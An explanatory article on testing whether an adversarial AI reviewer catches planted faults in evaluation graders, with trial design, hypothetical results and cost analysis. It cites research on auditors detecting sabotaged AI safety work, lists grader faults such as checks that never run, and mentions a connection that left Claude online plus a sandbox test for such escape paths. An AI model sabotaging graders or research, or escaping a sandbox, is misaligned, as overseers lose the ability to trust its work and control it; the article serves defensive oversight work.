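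Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its models. This review costs little, but Claude may make the same errors as other Claude models that worked on the material. The report also lists pull request reviews among the measures that can block harmful actions, so a weak code reviewer can leave a gap in the safeguards.

### A trial with planted faults

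A team can test whether an adversarial critic would catch faults in its own tooling by planting some. A grader is a good place to start, because the team can run it on any answer and see the score.

1. Copy the grader to a separate repository, so that nobody can put a faulty version into use by accident.
2. Make 80 versions of the copy. Plant one fault in each of 40 of them, and make only harmless edits to the other 40.
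3. For each fault, find an answer that the original and the faulty version score differently. A fault that never changes a score isn't worth planting.
4. Give every version to an ordinary reviewer and to an adversarial one. Both should use the same model, start in a new conversation and have the same budget.
5. Have people who don't know which reviewer wrote a finding decide whether it is correct.

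The team can base the faults on real ones. It might plant a check that never runs, like those in the MBPP benchmark, or a default that counts unfinished answers as safe. Some faults should be missing lines, since reviewers tend to overlook those. A person or a model other than the reviewer should plant the faults, because a model might easily recognise the kinds of mistake it would think of itself.

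The equal budget matters most when the adversarial reviewer runs many attacks. If those attacks cost $4 per version and an ordinary reading costs $1, the ordinary reviewer should get another $3 for more readings. The team could also add a third reviewer with ordinary instructions plus a request for a fuller list of findings, since that request alone helped some models in Yang and colleagues' tests.

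Suppose the results look like this:

| | Ordinary reviewer | Adversarial reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found (of 40) | 18 | 26 |
| Clean versions wrongly flagged (of 40) | 4 | 12 |

The adversarial reviewer's recall is 65%, compared with 45% for the ordinary reviewer. Suppose the adversarial reviewer found 11 faults that the ordinary one missed, and missed 3 that the ordinary one found. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. With twice as many faults and the same proportions, the chance would fall to about 0.4%. A trial with only 10 or 20 faults would therefore provide very little evidence about which reviewer is better.

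The adversarial reviewer also wrongly flagged three times as many clean versions, so it may simply be more willing to report problems. To find out, the team can have both reviewers state their confidence in each finding, then drop the adversarial reviewer's least confident findings until it flags only four clean versions, as the other reviewer did. If it still finds 25 faults, it is better at recognising them, but if it finds 19, the instruction mostly made it less cautious.

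Half the versions in the trial are faulty, which is far more than in daily work. If 2% of real changes to the grader had a serious fault, then in 1,000 changes the ordinary reviewer would find 9 of the 20 faults and wrongly flag 98 changes. The adversarial reviewer would find 13 and wrongly flag 294. Each extra fault found would bring 49 extra false alarms, which would take about eight hours to check at ten minutes each. That seems worthwhile for a grader that helps decide whether to release a model, but probably not for one that ranks drafts of a help page.

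The team could reduce this work by having the reviewer supply an answer that the grader scores wrongly. A program can run the grader on that answer, though a person may still have to decide the right score.

Some reported problems will be old bugs in the original grader. The team should fix these and count them separately, not as false alarms. They may be the most valuable result of the trial.

Planted faults are usually easier to find than real ones, so the recall figures will probably be too high. Results on a related task also suggest keeping expectations modest. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that people did little better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research, and that the best models probably did somewhat better.

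A grader trial also can't show whether a critic would catch faults outside the code it reads, such as the connection that left Claude online. To test this, the team could set up a sandbox with no AI agent in it, leave open a path to a harmless server the team owns, and tell the reviewers that the sandbox is sealed. A reviewer would pass only if it tried to connect.
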